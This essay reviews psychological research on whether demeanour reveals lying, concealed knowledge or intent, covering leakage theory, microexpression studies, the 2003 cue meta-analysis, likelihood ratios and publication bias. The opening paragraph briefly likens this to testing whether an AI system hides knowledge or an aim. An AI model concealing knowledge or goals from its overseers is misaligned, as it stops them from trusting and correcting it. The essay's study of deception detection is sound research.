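# Whether demeanour reveals concealed knowledge or intent

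## Demeanour, cues and how much a cue can prove

Demeanour is how a person looks, sounds and moves while speaking, as distinct from what they say. Jurors watch a witness's face, police officers watch a suspect's hands, and border officials watch travellers who have not yet spoken, all on the theory that someone who is lying or hiding something will show it. When researchers in 58 countries asked people how they can tell that someone is lying, 64% answered that liars avert their eyes and 28% named nervousness (Vrij and Fisher, 2020, *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*). Of 99 British police officers who answered a similar question, 73% mentioned averted eyes. Psychologists have studied the matter since the 1960s and still disagree about how much of the popular theory is correct. Researchers who test AI systems now face a similar question about whether a system's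 behaviour, or a measurement taken inside it, can establish that it is hiding knowledge or an aim.

Suppose a lawyer asks a witness where she was on the evening of a burglary. She sweats, looks away and answers that she was at home. To judge from her demeanour whether she was at home, an observer has to make several inferences, usually without noticing that there is more than one. He takes the sweat and the averted eyes to mean fear, or the strain of making something up. He takes the fear or strain to mean that she is lying. Then he takes the lie to be about the burglary, though she may have other things to hide.

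### Lying, concealing, planning

It matters which conclusion the observer is after. Deception is a deliberate attempt to mislead, so if the witness has the wrong week in mind and sincerely believes that she was at home, she is mistaken and there is no lie for her manner to show. People who read fidgeting as a sign of unreliable testimony tend to run the two together. (It does not seem to work for honest error either: *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments* reports that fidgeting, covering the face and shifting the eyes did not reliably separate eyewitnesses' correct statements from their incorrect ones.)

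Concealed knowledge is information that a person has and does not report. A witness could know who broke into a house and never say anything false, because nobody asks her the right question. Concealing and lying may also look different, so a sign of lying need not appear when someone only conceals. In *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times*, participants picked a card and then faced a real person who tried to read their eyes. Sometimes they concealed which card they had picked, and sometimes they tried to make the other person believe they had picked a different one. The experimenters separated the two tasks because earlier work had found different eye movements in each.

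Intent concerns a future act, so a traveller who plans an attack may not have lied to anyone. Vrij and Fisher point out that in a station or at a concert there may be no statement to examine, and that nearly all research on non-verbal signs of deception deals with people who sit and answer questions. People move differently when they walk about in silence, so it is unclear whether findings from interviews apply to crowds.

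Demeanour also differs from the content of speech. Suppose the witness adds that she was watching the football and that her neighbour knocked at nine. The lawyer can check this with the neighbour, but he has no comparable way to check the sweat. Researchers also measure features of the content, such as how detailed and clear the account is and whether it contradicts itself. Any observable feature of behaviour or speech that may differ between lies and truths is usually called a cue, so a glance at the floor and a missing detail are both cues. In *Cues and Cue Theories*, Timothy Levine, a communication researcher who is probably the best-known critic of cues, compares a cue to a single star and demeanour to the constellation, because people give off many correlated signals together and observers take in the whole display.

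### From the sweat to the secret

It is easy to misread people's feelings from their behaviour. A witness may sweat because the courtroom is hot, or look away because she is trying to remember or because she always looks away. In *Errors in Detecting Lies*, Paul Ekman, the psychologist most closely associated with the idea that lies show in the face, calls the failure to allow for people's habits the Brokaw hazard. He named it after the television interviewer Tom Brokaw, who treated roundabout answers as a sign of lying. Some people give roundabout answers about everything, and others look afraid or distressed whatever they feel. An observer who has never met someone before cannot tell whether she has departed from her usual manner, and observers in court or at a border are almost always in that position.

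The inference also fails in the other direction, because people can be frightened without looking it. Vrij and Fisher describe two experiments by Mann, Deeb and colleagues in which some participants smuggled an object during a ferry crossing and others carried nothing illicit. The smugglers later reported having felt considerably more nervous than the others. In the first experiment, observers who watched the videotapes saw no difference in nervousness between the groups. In the second, two strangers secretly working for the experimenters approached the participants on board, and observers thought the smugglers looked calmer than the others. Similarly, police officers who watched taped interviews with real suspects in murder, rape and arson cases rated the suspects as more nervous when they were telling the truth than when they were lying.

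Vrij and Fisher offer two explanations. Liars do not assume others will believe them, so they try to look calm, while truthful people see less need to manage their appearance. Lying is also often mentally demanding, which by itself makes people move less. Both explanations are plausible, but the ferry results do not show which one accounts for the behaviour, or whether the same one applies to both experiments.

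Even an observer who correctly recognises that a witness is afraid cannot tell from the fear alone what caused it. Ekman accepts that liars have reasons for strong feeling, including fear of being caught, guilt and sometimes delight at fooling someone. But other things can cause the same emotions, and he calls forgetting this the Othello error. Othello sees that Desdemona is frightened and concludes that she has betrayed him, when she is frightened because he does not believe her. An innocent person under suspicion may likewise fear more questioning, a search or a conviction. The accusation itself can cause the nervousness that the accuser then treats as confirmation.

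Hidden fear is no better evidence of lying than open fear. A truthful witness may try to suppress her fear because she worries it will make her look guilty. Ekman says the expression that remains, perhaps only in the eyebrows, is likely to be the same one a frightened liar shows.

Signs of mental effort can also have innocent causes. Levine notes that an account may be thin or halting because the event was long ago, the person was not paying attention, or her memory is poor. He says he lacks visual memory, so he would struggle to describe what something looked like even if he were being honest. Physiological measurements have the same problem, because heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size respond to uncertainty and danger in general. *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding* attributes much of the field's difficulty to the lack of any physiological indicator specific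 to deception, which leaves researchers to measure its by-products.

Even when a person is lying, the lie does not show which fact they are hiding. The Paul Ekman Group warns against presuming that a person who conceals an emotion is lying about the topic that interests the interviewer. The witness may have spent the evening with someone she is not supposed to be seeing. She would then be afraid, and lying about exactly what the lawyer asked, but she would still have had nothing to do with the burglary. A lie is even weaker evidence of a plan for the future, since people hide many things they do not intend to act on.

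### How much a sign is worth

An experiment can test whether a cue accompanies lying without establishing what the witness feels or why. Researchers have some people lie and others tell the truth, then compare how strongly each group shows the cue. They report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the average for lies minus the average for truths, divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individuals scatter around their average). A positive *d* means that the cue is stronger in lies.

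Liars on average provide fewer details than truth tellers, but the difference (*d*) is only a fifth to a third of a standard deviation. Levine compares this to the gap between two students who score 73% and 76% on an exam where the class average is 75% and the standard deviation is 10 points. Few teachers would feel confident judging from those scores which student knows more.

To apply such a figure to the witness takes two more quantities. The likelihood ratio of a sign is how many times more probable the sign is if the person is lying than if she is truthful. The base rate is the share of liars among all the people under judgment. Where there is other evidence about this particular person, such as a partial fingerprint, a more specific starting probability takes the place of the base rate. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, then has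 a simple form when one writes probabilities as odds (the chance that she is lying divided by the chance that she is not):

$$\text{odds after the sign} = \text{odds before the sign} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Now put in a number. The impression that a speaker is tense has a *d* of 0.27, a figure from a 2003 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many earlier ones) that Vrij and Fisher cite. They note that this is higher than the value for any single non-verbal sign of nervousness, the best of which, voice pitch, stands at 0.21. Assume that tension follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and flag everyone who is tenser than the point midway between the two averages. The share of liars above that point is

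$$\Phi(d/2) = \Phi(0.135) = 55.4\%$$

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. By symmetry the share of truth tellers above the point is 44.6%. The likelihood ratio is 55.4 divided by 44.6, or 1.24.

If the court had a 10% suspicion that the witness was lying, the odds were 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplied by 1.24 they become 0.138, which is a probability of about 12%. The same result may be easier to see as a head count. Among 1,000 witnesses of whom 100 lie, the rule flags 55 of the liars and about 400 of the 900 truth tellers. Roughly one flagged witness in eight is lying, against one in ten before anybody looked at them. (Where liars or attackers are much rarer than that, as among airline passengers, nearly everyone the rule flags is innocent.)

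This witness is dripping with sweat, but even such an obvious sign of tension is weaker evidence than one would think. Suppose the cut-off moves up to two standard deviations above the average truth teller, so that it catches only the most conspicuously tense 2.3% of honest people. On the same assumptions, it catches only 4.2% of liars. The likelihood ratio rises to 1.84, which raises the 10% suspicion to 17%. For comparison, a cue with a *d* of 2, at the midway cut-off, would flag 84% of liars and 16% of truth tellers and would raise the same suspicion to 37%. That would be a very good cue by the standards of this field, but the witness would still be more likely honest than not.

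A sign is evidence of lying only to the extent that it is more common among liars than among truthful people in the same position. It doesn't matter how striking the sign is, or how natural it seems that a liar would show it. The clearest example is averted eyes, the sign that most people in the world name first. It appears about equally in lies and truths, according to the meta-analytic evidence that Vrij and Fisher review, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a witness's glance at the floor should barely change the court's suspicion. A supposed sign of deception can even be more common among truthful people. In the second ferry experiment, the smugglers looked less nervous than the non-smugglers by 0.60 of a standard deviation, so a nervous look on that ferry would have lowered a 10% suspicion of smuggling to about 6%.

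Innocent explanations weaken the cue as evidence. A hot room, a roundabout manner and the fear of being disbelieved all raise the share of truthful people who show the sign, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. An observer should therefore compare the witness with honest witnesses under hostile questioning. Comparing her with a relaxed person chatting at home will make her behaviour seem far more telling than it is.

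By the same arithmetic, a calm manner counts slightly in a witness's favour. Suspicion of someone below the midway cut-off falls from 10% to about 8%. Ekman says more bluntly that the absence of a sign is not evidence of truth, though for a sign this weak the two positions hardly differ in practice. He also describes how the likelihood ratio can fail altogether if the other person knows what the observer is looking for. In his example, a poker player coughs whenever he bluffs, for hours, until his opponent has learned the pattern, and then coughs while holding a winning hand when the largest pot of the night is at stake.

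Levine draws the harshest conclusion from numbers of this size. He accepts that a gambler who bet on a weak cue over thousands of statements would come out ahead, but holds that cues don't help at all to judge a single statement. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the move from 10% to 12% applies to a single witness too. His practical point is harder to answer. To use the cue on her, the court would need a cut-off, and the example has one only because an experimenter knew who was lying and scored both groups on a common scale. A juror watching one witness sweat has no such scale and must rely on his own sense of how much sweat is too much.

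## The view that lies show in behaviour

Ekman lists many ways to misread a frightened face, but he believes that some lies show in the face. The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, who suggested that people trying to hide a strong emotion cannot hide all of it, because they cannot control some of their facial muscles. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*, add a neurological explanation, which is that one area of the brain controls voluntary movements of the face and another controls spontaneous ones. When someone tries to hide an emotion, both areas act on the same muscles, and the spontaneous expression may appear briefly.

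### Leakage

In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969), Ekman and Friesen built a theory of lying on the idea that lies show in behaviour. They distinguished leakage from deception clues. Leakage is the involuntary display of what someone is trying to hide, as when a patient tells her doctor that she feels much better and her face briefly shows despair. A deception clue suggests only that she is hiding something. If her speech suddenly turns stilted, the doctor may suspect that she is making something up, but he doesn't learn what she really feels. Leakage is the more ambitious claim, but what leaks is usually a feeling, and it is hard to see how a face could reveal a fact such as a burglar's name.

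People know what their faces are doing better than they know what their hands and legs are doing, so *Unobtrusive Deception Detection* treats the hands and legs as likelier places for a leak. The face is both well controlled and very expressive. Ekman and Friesen wrote, in a line Ekman (1988) later quoted, that "the face is equipped to lie the most and leak the most". An observer who takes in the whole face at once will therefore see a mixture of the false message and the true one. Ekman complained that earlier experimenters had counted all smiles and laughter together, which would hide any difference between a happy smile and one that covers distress. When he and his colleagues separated the types, liars gave fewer happy smiles and more that covered distress.

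Ekman and Friesen's best-known experiment used student nurses. In the honest condition, a nurse watched a pleasant film and described her reactions to an interviewer. In the deceptive condition, she watched amputations and severe burns and had to conceal her distress while the interviewer asked whether she was telling the truth. Untrained students who saw clips of the nurses' faces could not tell the honest ones from the deceptive ones. Ekman and Friesen argued that the signs were too brief for untrained eyes, and reported that four experienced facial analysts had judged most of the clips correctly.

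Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023) point out in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* that the report on the four analysts gave no procedure, criteria, detailed results or assurance that the analysts worked blind. They also think the nurses had ordinary reasons to show two expressions at once, since a good nurse should look both sympathetic and composed. The design has a further problem, because no nurse watched the burns and then spoke honestly about them, so a trace of disgust could be a sign of lying or just of having watched an amputation.

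### Four reasons for a liar to behave differently

In 1981 the psychologists Miron Zuckerman, Bella DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal extended the theory to four causes. The first is arousal, the body's general activation under stress, which should raise the pitch of the voice and make people fidget. The second is specific feelings about the lie, which should produce particular expressions, such as fear in the face. The third is mental effort, because liars have to invent a story and keep it consistent, so they should pause more and gesture less. The fourth is that liars try to control their behaviour to look honest, and may overdo it and seem stiff or rehearsed.

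Ekman concentrates on the liar's emotions. In *Why Don't We Catch Liars?* he argues that only lies with high stakes are likely to arouse fear, guilt or the pleasure of fooling someone (which he calls duping delight) strongly enough to betray the liar. Strong emotion may also disrupt liars' thinking and make their stories evasive or implausible. On this account, liars who feel different emotions should behave differently, and someone who sees nothing wrong in the lie has no guilt to show. For example, *Nonverbal cues to deception* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that highly manipulative people, who tend to feel less guilt, keep more eye contact than other people when they lie.

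However, the four causes often have opposite effects on the same behaviour. Li and colleagues, who treat arousal and feelings together as emotion, derive the following predictions for liars.

| Behaviour | Emotion | Mental effort | Attempted control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching or scratching oneself | more | less | less |
| Looking away | more | more | less |
| Gestures that illustrate speech | no prediction | fewer | fewer |

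One study tested 50 Chinese adults. Half took 200 yuan from a wallet and told an interviewer in police uniform that they had spent the time playing poker. The other half really had played poker. The liars touched themselves more and looked away for longer, which fits the emotional account. But if they had touched themselves less, mental effort or control would have explained it. A theory that allows all three causes can fail such a test only if its holders say beforehand which cause will dominate.

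Blinking is also an ambiguous sign of lying, because tension should make a liar blink more and concentration should make her blink less. Li and colleagues cite a study of police interviews in which suspects blinked less when they lied, and an experiment in which lying made people blink more. Patterson and colleagues report that the biologist Robert Trivers expected liars to blink less, while the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) put rapid blinking on its list of suspicious behaviours for airport officers.

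### Microexpressions

The most famous form of leakage is the microexpression, a facial expression of emotion too short for most people to notice. The psychologists Ernest Haggard and Kenneth Isaacs came across it while running films of psychotherapy sessions at different speeds. A patient's face would occasionally change from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or about an eighth to a fifth of a second. Ekman and Friesen found a more dramatic case in a film of a depressed patient who was hiding her plan to kill herself. She looked cheerful at normal speed, but frame by frame they saw an intense expression of distress. (The story still appears in the introductions of engineering papers, among them *Dual Temporal Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Micro-Expression Recognition*.)

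Ekman's books made microexpressions popular and usually put their length at between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. According to Matsumoto and Hwang, nobody had ever established those limits by measuring the expressions of people who were concealing an emotion. When researchers finally looked for such short expressions in liars, they found few:

- In an experiment where people faked or hid their reactions to emotional pictures, about 22% of participants showed any microexpression, and these made up 2% of all expressions.
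- Among people who pleaded on television for the return of a missing relative, half of whom had killed the relative, microexpressions were rare and about equally common in killers and genuine pleaders.
- In stories of real and feigned remorse, they appeared in fewer than 20% of the stories and did not separate the two.

Another study found that they failed to distinguish liars even when the emotion was intense.

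Matsumoto, a psychologist at San Francisco State University, and Hwang thought the time limit was at fault. Ordinary expressions of emotion last from about half a second to four seconds, so they counted anything up to half a second as a microexpression and also tried shorter limits. Their 77 participants were European Americans and Chinese immigrants in the United States. The researchers told some to steal a $100 cheque and others only to look at it. Participants would earn a bonus if they convinced the interviewers they were honest, and would otherwise have to spend an extra hour on a questionnaire. On average, they rated the severity of these consequences 5.75 out of 10.

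Before the theft, each participant went through a mock security checkpoint with a metal detector and a uniformed interviewer, who asked seven questions in about two minutes. The analysis covered the three questions on which would-be thieves had to lie. Two coders who did not know who was lying recorded each emotional expression and how long it lasted. The researchers pooled anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness because each was rare.

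With the traditional maximum duration of a fifth of a second, one liar showed a negative expression. Raising the limit to 0.3 seconds brought the number to four, too few for a statistically reliable difference. At half a second, 19 of 40 liars had shown at least one negative expression, against 3 of 36 truth tellers (one participant is missing from this count). Classifying everyone who showed one as a liar would have been correct for 68.4% of participants. The likelihood ratio is about 5.7, enough to raise a 10% suspicion of lying to 39%, which is far more than a tense manner could raise it.

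That figure depends heavily on three truth tellers, though, and it is unclear whether microexpressions produced the result. When Matsumoto and Hwang counted every negative expression up to six seconds long, they classified 75% of participants correctly. Expressions shorter than one second gave the best result, 77.6%, but the researchers tried that limit only after the main analysis, and it is twice as long as their own definition of a microexpression allows. Shortness did seem to matter somewhat, because expressions longer than a second did not reliably separate the groups. But the researchers decline to say whether the short expressions were involuntary, and they had no direct evidence that anyone was suppressing them. They call the study exploratory and ask for a larger one with hypotheses registered in advance.

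A separate study, *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear*, also suggests that expressions are shorter in lies. Lip stretching, which is part of a fearful expression, lasted a median of 267 milliseconds in clips of people lying and 400 milliseconds in clips of people telling the truth. Only about a third of the lip stretches in the lying clips were short enough to meet the traditional limit, compared with a fifth in the truthful clips.

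### The modern defence

Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, argue that critics have read too much into the 2003 meta-analysis, which found most cues weak or absent. They object first that its experiments mostly used trivial lies, which participants told because an experimenter asked them to, with no consequences if nobody believed them. In the meta-analysis, the *d* for voice pitch was 0.59 in studies with motivated liars and close to zero in studies with unmotivated ones. This supports the theory, but with the midway cut-off used earlier, a *d* of 0.59 would still only raise a 10% suspicion to about 15%.

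They also object that the meta-analysis scored each cue separately. According to Matsumoto (2018), this should matter because people have several thoughts and feelings at once, and each may show in a different behaviour. One liar might look afraid, fidget and speak in a flat voice, while another might do only two of these. Cues that are weak on average could then be more useful in combination.

The third complaint concerns the face. The older studies recorded things like raised brows, sneers and undifferentiated smiles, and the meta-analysis did not test whether recognisable expressions of fear or disgust separate liars from truth tellers. No one had yet published a peer-reviewed test of microexpressions in lying, either. Matsumoto and Wilson therefore seem plainly right that it is wrong to cite the meta-analysis as evidence against microexpressions. They are less careful with their own evidence,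 writing that microexpressions begin to separate liars from truth tellers at around 0.30 seconds, when the 2018 data show a reliable difference only from 0.40.

In *Clusters of Nonverbal Behavior Differentiate Truths and Lies about Future Malicious Intent*, Matsumoto and Hwang (2020) tested combinations of behaviours using recordings of the same checkpoint interviews, now with 226 participants from four ethnic groups. They measured 21 behaviours in the face, gestures, body and voice. Behaviours from a single channel correctly classified between 57% and 60% of participants as liars or truth tellers. Using all channels together raised this to 76.0%, while a formula with fewer behaviours reached 65.9%. Disgust, shrugs, swaying and fidgeting were more common in liars, and truth tellers had a wider range of pitch.

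Those percentages describe how well each formula sorts the people whose data produced it. Matsumoto and Hwang had 21 behaviours to choose from and had not predicted which would matter, so some would line up with lying by luck. They checked for this by running the same procedure on random numbers, which identified lies with 63.0% accuracy, or 57.7% with the simpler formula. The real behaviours beat the random numbers by 13 and 8 points. The true margins may be smaller, because usable recordings of body movements existed for only 139 interviews, while the random check used the full sample, and a formula fitted to fewer people picks up more noise.

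Both researchers and Wilson work for Humintell, a company that sells training in reading such behaviour, and Matsumoto is its director. The TSA paid for the 2020 study. (*Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* notes that Ekman also sells a microexpression course, which few peer-reviewed studies have examined.) These ties don't make the findings false, but they are a good reason to want the work repeated by people without a commercial interest.

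Matsumoto and Wilson treat behavioural signs as indicators that the speaker has something in mind besides what she is saying, not as proof that she is lying. If she looks angry while praising a colleague, she may be lying, or she may be annoyed by the question. An interviewer should respond by asking more. They add that verbal cues don't prove a lie either, since an honest account can also be thin or inconsistent. This makes the view much easier to defend, but of little help to a juror who has to decide whether a witness is lying.

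Matsumoto and Wilson have an answer to the objection that innocent people are nervous too. In the 2018 study, liars showed more negative expressions on the questions they had to lie about than on the others, whereas truth tellers showed no reliable increase. They argue that general stress cannot explain the difference, because each person was compared with herself. This answers the objection for people who are always tense, but less well for someone who fears a particular question because she expects nobody to believe her answer. The truth tellers in that study were not such people, since they reported less fear, guilt and worry at the end of the session than at the start.

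### What the view predicts

Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, suspect that lying has no regular effect on behaviour. Other critics accept that liars can behave differently but think an interviewer has to create the difference with the right questions. Leakage theory makes predictions that follow from neither position. It predicts that signs appear even under routine questions, and that they grow when the liar has more to lose, even if the questions stay the same. It also predicts that the emotion that slips out is the one the person is hiding, and that people who hide an emotion show it more briefly than people who feel it equally strongly and have no reason to hide it.

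The checkpoint studies bear mainly on the first of these. They cannot match leaked emotions to hidden ones, because the 2018 analysis pooled all the negative emotions and participants reported their feelings only before and after the whole session. The larger data set also contains a result that is hard to reconcile with the theory. Truth tellers paused more and varied their pitch more than liars at the checkpoint, but liars did both more in a longer interview later in the same experiment. Matsumoto and Hwang suggest that the length of the interviews and the type of question caused the reversal, and concede that some of the findings may not replicate.

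## The view that behavioural cues to lying are faint

In a 2019 review, Aldert Vrij and colleagues concluded that the relationship between non-verbal cues and deception is "faint and unreliable". Researchers who take this view accept that liars and truth tellers differ a little on average, but they think the differences are too small, and vary too much between studies, to judge an individual by.

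Their main evidence is *Cues to deception* (2003), a meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues. Matsumoto and Wilson think critics have read too much into it. DePaulo had helped to write the 1981 four-cause theory of why lies show in behaviour, and the meta-analysis was partly a test of that theory. Researchers had cited the paper more than 3,300 times by early 2023.

### 158 cues

DePaulo and colleagues collected experiments that compared how people behaved when they lied with how they behaved when they told the truth. The experiments covered 120 separate samples, mostly of American students, who typically lied about their opinions, a film they had watched or a small misdeed staged in the laboratory. These samples yielded 1,338 estimates of 158 cues, from foot movements to the plausibility of the story.

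The team converted each estimate to a *d*. When one sample gave several estimates of the same cue, they averaged these first so that no group of people counted twice. They then averaged across samples, giving larger ones more weight, so a sample of 200 people counted about five times as much as one of 40.

Many older papers report only that some behaviour made no significant difference, and give no figures. (By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.) The team had little choice but to enter such results as zero. Some of them must have been small differences in one direction or the other, so this pulls the averages towards zero.

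Here are some of the results. The last column converts each *d* into the chance that a randomly chosen liar shows more of the behaviour than a randomly chosen truth teller, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. For a useless cue, that chance is 50%.

| Cue | *d* | Chance that the liar shows more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | 0.01 | 50% |
| Fidgeting with one's own body | −0.01 | 50% |
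| Shifts of posture | 0.05 | 51% |
| Voice pitch | 0.21 | 56% |
| Tension in the voice | 0.26 | 57% |
| Nervousness, as an overall impression | 0.27 | 58% |
| Dilation of the pupils (four samples) | 0.39 | 61% |
| Details in the account | −0.30 | 42% |

The behaviours people name first as signs of lying do not distinguish lies from truths. The result for eye contact draws on more than 30 samples, so a shortage of data does not explain it. Across the cues, the median effect size, ignoring direction, was 0.10. Someone using a cue of that strength to pick the lie from a pair of statements, one true and one false, would be right about 53% of the time.

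Voice pitch is a better cue, but the difference is still small. If women's voices average 200 hertz with a standard deviation of 20, a *d* of 0.21 means their pitch rises by about 4 hertz, or roughly a third of a semitone, when they lie. A listener who has never met the speaker faces the Brokaw hazard, because he doesn't know her normal pitch.

Pupil dilation has the largest figure in the table but the least evidence behind it, and a juror across a courtroom would struggle to see it. The figure for details concerns what liars say, so it is not evidence that demeanour itself reveals lying.

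Liars were also less forthcoming than honest people, and their accounts were less compelling. Honest people more often corrected themselves mid-account or admitted forgetting something, which a suspicious listener might well hold against them.

### Tense, but not fidgety

Liars seem more nervous overall than truth-tellers, even though the two groups barely differ in eye contact, posture or fidgeting. This looks odd at first because it is unclear where else the nervousness would show.

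The two kinds of figure differ partly because researchers measure them differently. For fidgeting, a coder counts or times the movements. For overall nervousness, someone watches or listens to the speaker and gives a rating, which can reflect everything they notice, including signs that no researcher thought to count.

Adding up weak signs does make a stronger one, though more slowly than one might hope. If *n* behaviours are unrelated to each other and each has the same *d*, the *d* of their total is

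$$d_{\text{total}} = d\,\sqrt{n}$$

It would take 29 unrelated behaviours, each as weak as shifts of posture (0.05), to reach the 0.27 for overall nervousness. A seated person does not make that many unrelated kinds of small movement, so the raters probably did not get their impression from small movements alone.

The voice is a better candidate. Tension and pitch, at 0.26 and 0.21, would together give about 0.33 if they were unrelated. They surely are related, so the real figure is lower, but a rater who only listened might still detect most of the 0.27 difference in overall nervousness. This is a guess from the averages, and the experiments that measured overall nervousness only partly overlapped with those that measured the voice.

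Counts also discard information. A coder who counts self-touching gives the same score to a man who idly scratches his ear and to a man who starts rubbing his neck when asked a difficult question. A rater may notice the timing. But a rater may also call a speaker nervous because his thin, hesitant story made a poor impression. In that case, some of the 0.27 comes from the story.

Nervousness has a weak connection with lying, so it would be wrong to cite the meta-analysis as proof that there is none. But popular advice about spotting liars concerns particular movements, which are the cues with the least evidence behind them.

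### Why liars might behave like everyone else

Leakage theorists can explain figures close to zero by saying that the lies were too trivial to arouse much emotion. DePaulo and colleagues instead explained them by noting that honest people also work at how they come across. Truthful and lying witnesses both pick their words, try to look sincere and worry about seeming evasive. The main difference is that the liar is claiming something she knows to be untrue.

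This account gives reason to expect mild differences, but not a burst of guilt or fear. A liar may commit herself less fully to what she says because she does not believe it. She has less material to draw on than someone who was there, and she may try more deliberately to seem sincere, which can make her sincerity look a little strained. The results fit this account fairly well, since liars came across as somewhat tenser and less forthcoming, but no single behaviour gave them away.

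Practice also helps the liar. When DePaulo and other colleagues asked students to keep diaries in the 1990s, the students recorded about two lies a day and regarded most of them as unimportant. People who lie that often and without much guilt probably do not look very different when they lie.

This explanation is limited because it covers small social lies best, and a student who lies about enjoying a film is in a very different position from a murder suspect. DePaulo and her colleagues knew this, and found that cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed. How far serious lies differ from trivial ones is a separate dispute with its own evidence.

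### Voices, hands and averages

The psychologists Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt did meta-analyses of vocal cues in 2006 and visible ones in 2007. In the vocal studies, liars spoke at a slightly higher pitch and took slightly longer to begin answering. Both differences were about as small as the one DePaulo and her colleagues had found for pitch.

Only three of about a dozen visible behaviours were reliably linked to lying. Liars nodded less, moved their hands less and moved their feet and legs less. Most people expect liars to move more, as would be likely if lying mainly caused agitation. Moving less is consistent with both mental effort and an attempt to control one's behaviour, so it doesn't show which is the cause.

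These results broadly agree with the 2003 figures but do not independently confirm them, because the number of experiments on lying is limited and the two teams drew on many of the same ones. Any fault those experiments share will affect both sets of averages.

There is also a limit to what any average can prove. Imagine that liars blink more than truth tellers in half of all experiments, by 0.4 of a standard deviation, and blink less in the other half by the same amount. The average is zero, yet every experiment contains a real difference. That could really be true of blinking, given the opposite effects of tension and concentration. Levine has pointed out that individual experiments often seem to contradict the overall averages, which is what one would see if effects changed direction with the situation. (It is also what one would see if the individual experiments were mostly picking up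 chance.)

This offers defenders of cues some comfort, but it doesn't help an observer in court much. He would need to know whether liars blink more or less in the situation he is watching, and nobody has given him a reliable way to tell. An experiment might still support a cue if researchers changed the situation deliberately and predicted in advance which way the cue would go.

### Could the true differences be smaller still?

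The psychologist Timothy Luke argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that many of the published figures relied on so far may be greatly inflated. He blames selective publication, the small number of estimates behind some cues, and the experiments' low power, which is their chance of getting a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size.

The average sample in the meta-analysis had about 41 people. An experiment of that size has a power of 0.06 to detect a true difference of 0.10, the median effect, so it would miss a typical cue about 94 times in 100. The chance of a significant result would be almost as high, at 5%, if there were no difference at all.

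The rare studies that find a significant difference are a bigger problem than those that don't. If half of the 41 people lie and half tell the truth, the difference between them has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. Any significant result for this cue therefore overestimates its size at least sixfold. Close to one in five of these results will also be in the wrong direction, with truth tellers showing more of a behaviour that is actually slightly more common in liars.

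To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, the researcher would need about 1,570 liars and as many truth tellers. That is far more people than experimenters in this field usually recruit. (The figures assume separate groups. Where the same people both lie and tell the truth, each person serves as her own comparison and the experiment is more sensitive, so a power of 0.06 is too gloomy for some of the studies.)

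None of this would bias a meta-analysis that included every result, because overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. But they don't cancel out when significant results are more likely to be published.

Suppose that 40 laboratories test a cue that has nothing to do with lying, each with 41 people. On average, one of them will find a significant difference in the expected direction by luck, and it will be large, about three quarters of a standard deviation. The other 39 results will scatter around zero. If journals publish the lucky result and three of the others, the average of the four will be a *d* of a little under 0.2, which is almost the published figure for voice pitch.

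About a dozen samples measured pitch, so the same explanation would require three lucky results and more than 100 unpublished ones. That would seem far-fetched if each unpublished result were a separate experiment, but a researcher can film 41 people once, measure 20 behaviours and report only the three with significant results. Even with 11 cues, the average number of estimates per sample, a researcher has about a 43% chance of at least one significant result if the cues are unrelated and none is real.

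Luke used Monte Carlo simulations to examine the problem. In these simulations, a computer generates many imaginary experiments with a true effect set by the programmer, who can then see how the average changes when disappointing results are missing. Luke concluded that the existing literature contains so little information that nobody can tell from it whether a given cue is real or a false positive.

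That claim concerns what the evidence can support, and does not establish that liars and truth tellers behave alike. A simulation can show that selective reporting would be enough to produce figures like the published ones, but the amount of selective reporting has to be assumed, because nobody can count the results that researchers left unpublished. DePaulo and her colleagues also entered zeros for unreported figures, which works against inflation, at least for the cues where they had to do this often. The two biases are hard to weigh against each other, but I think the larger figures based on few samples are the ones to distrust.

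Low statistical power is a problem for the critics too. If an experiment with 41 people finds no difference in fidgeting, that is hardly evidence that fidgeting is useless as a cue. But thirty samples of that size can together estimate the average difference to within about 0.11 standard deviations either way, if the true difference is the same in all of them. The claim that liars do not avert their eyes is therefore much better supported than any claim about exactly how tense they are.

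The inflation in the published figures makes little difference to the court with a 10% suspicion. If the true figure for tension is half the published one, a tense manner raises the suspicion to 11% instead of 12%.

### Effects that shrink

In 2015 Charles Bond and colleagues reported that the longer researchers have studied a cue, the smaller its average effect tends to be. This pattern, which Bond's team called a decline effect, fits Luke's argument.

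Selective publication would make a cue's average effect shrink as studies accumulate. The first paper on a new cue is likely to be published because its result is striking, and a striking result from a small sample is usually an overestimate. Later researchers repeat the experiment, get weaker results and publish some of them because the cue is by then well known, which brings the average closer to the true effect.

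However, the cues that researchers have studied longest are the ones everyone believes in, such as averted eyes and fidgeting. Liars have heard of these too and can take care to avoid them, so the effects might have been small from the beginning, for reasons unrelated to publication. To separate the two explanations, one would have to test whether later experiments on a single cue, done in the same way, give smaller differences than the early ones.

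A new cue with a large effect deserves suspicion, because either chance has exaggerated the effect or liars have not yet heard of the cue.

### What 50 researchers agree on

A survey of 50 researchers who study cues to lying suggests that they have not settled which cues work. Everyone invited had a doctorate or similar degree and had published experiments or other data on cues within the previous 15 years. The organisers asked respondents whether liars show each of eight cues more than truth tellers, less or about the same, and set 80% agreement as the threshold for a consensus.

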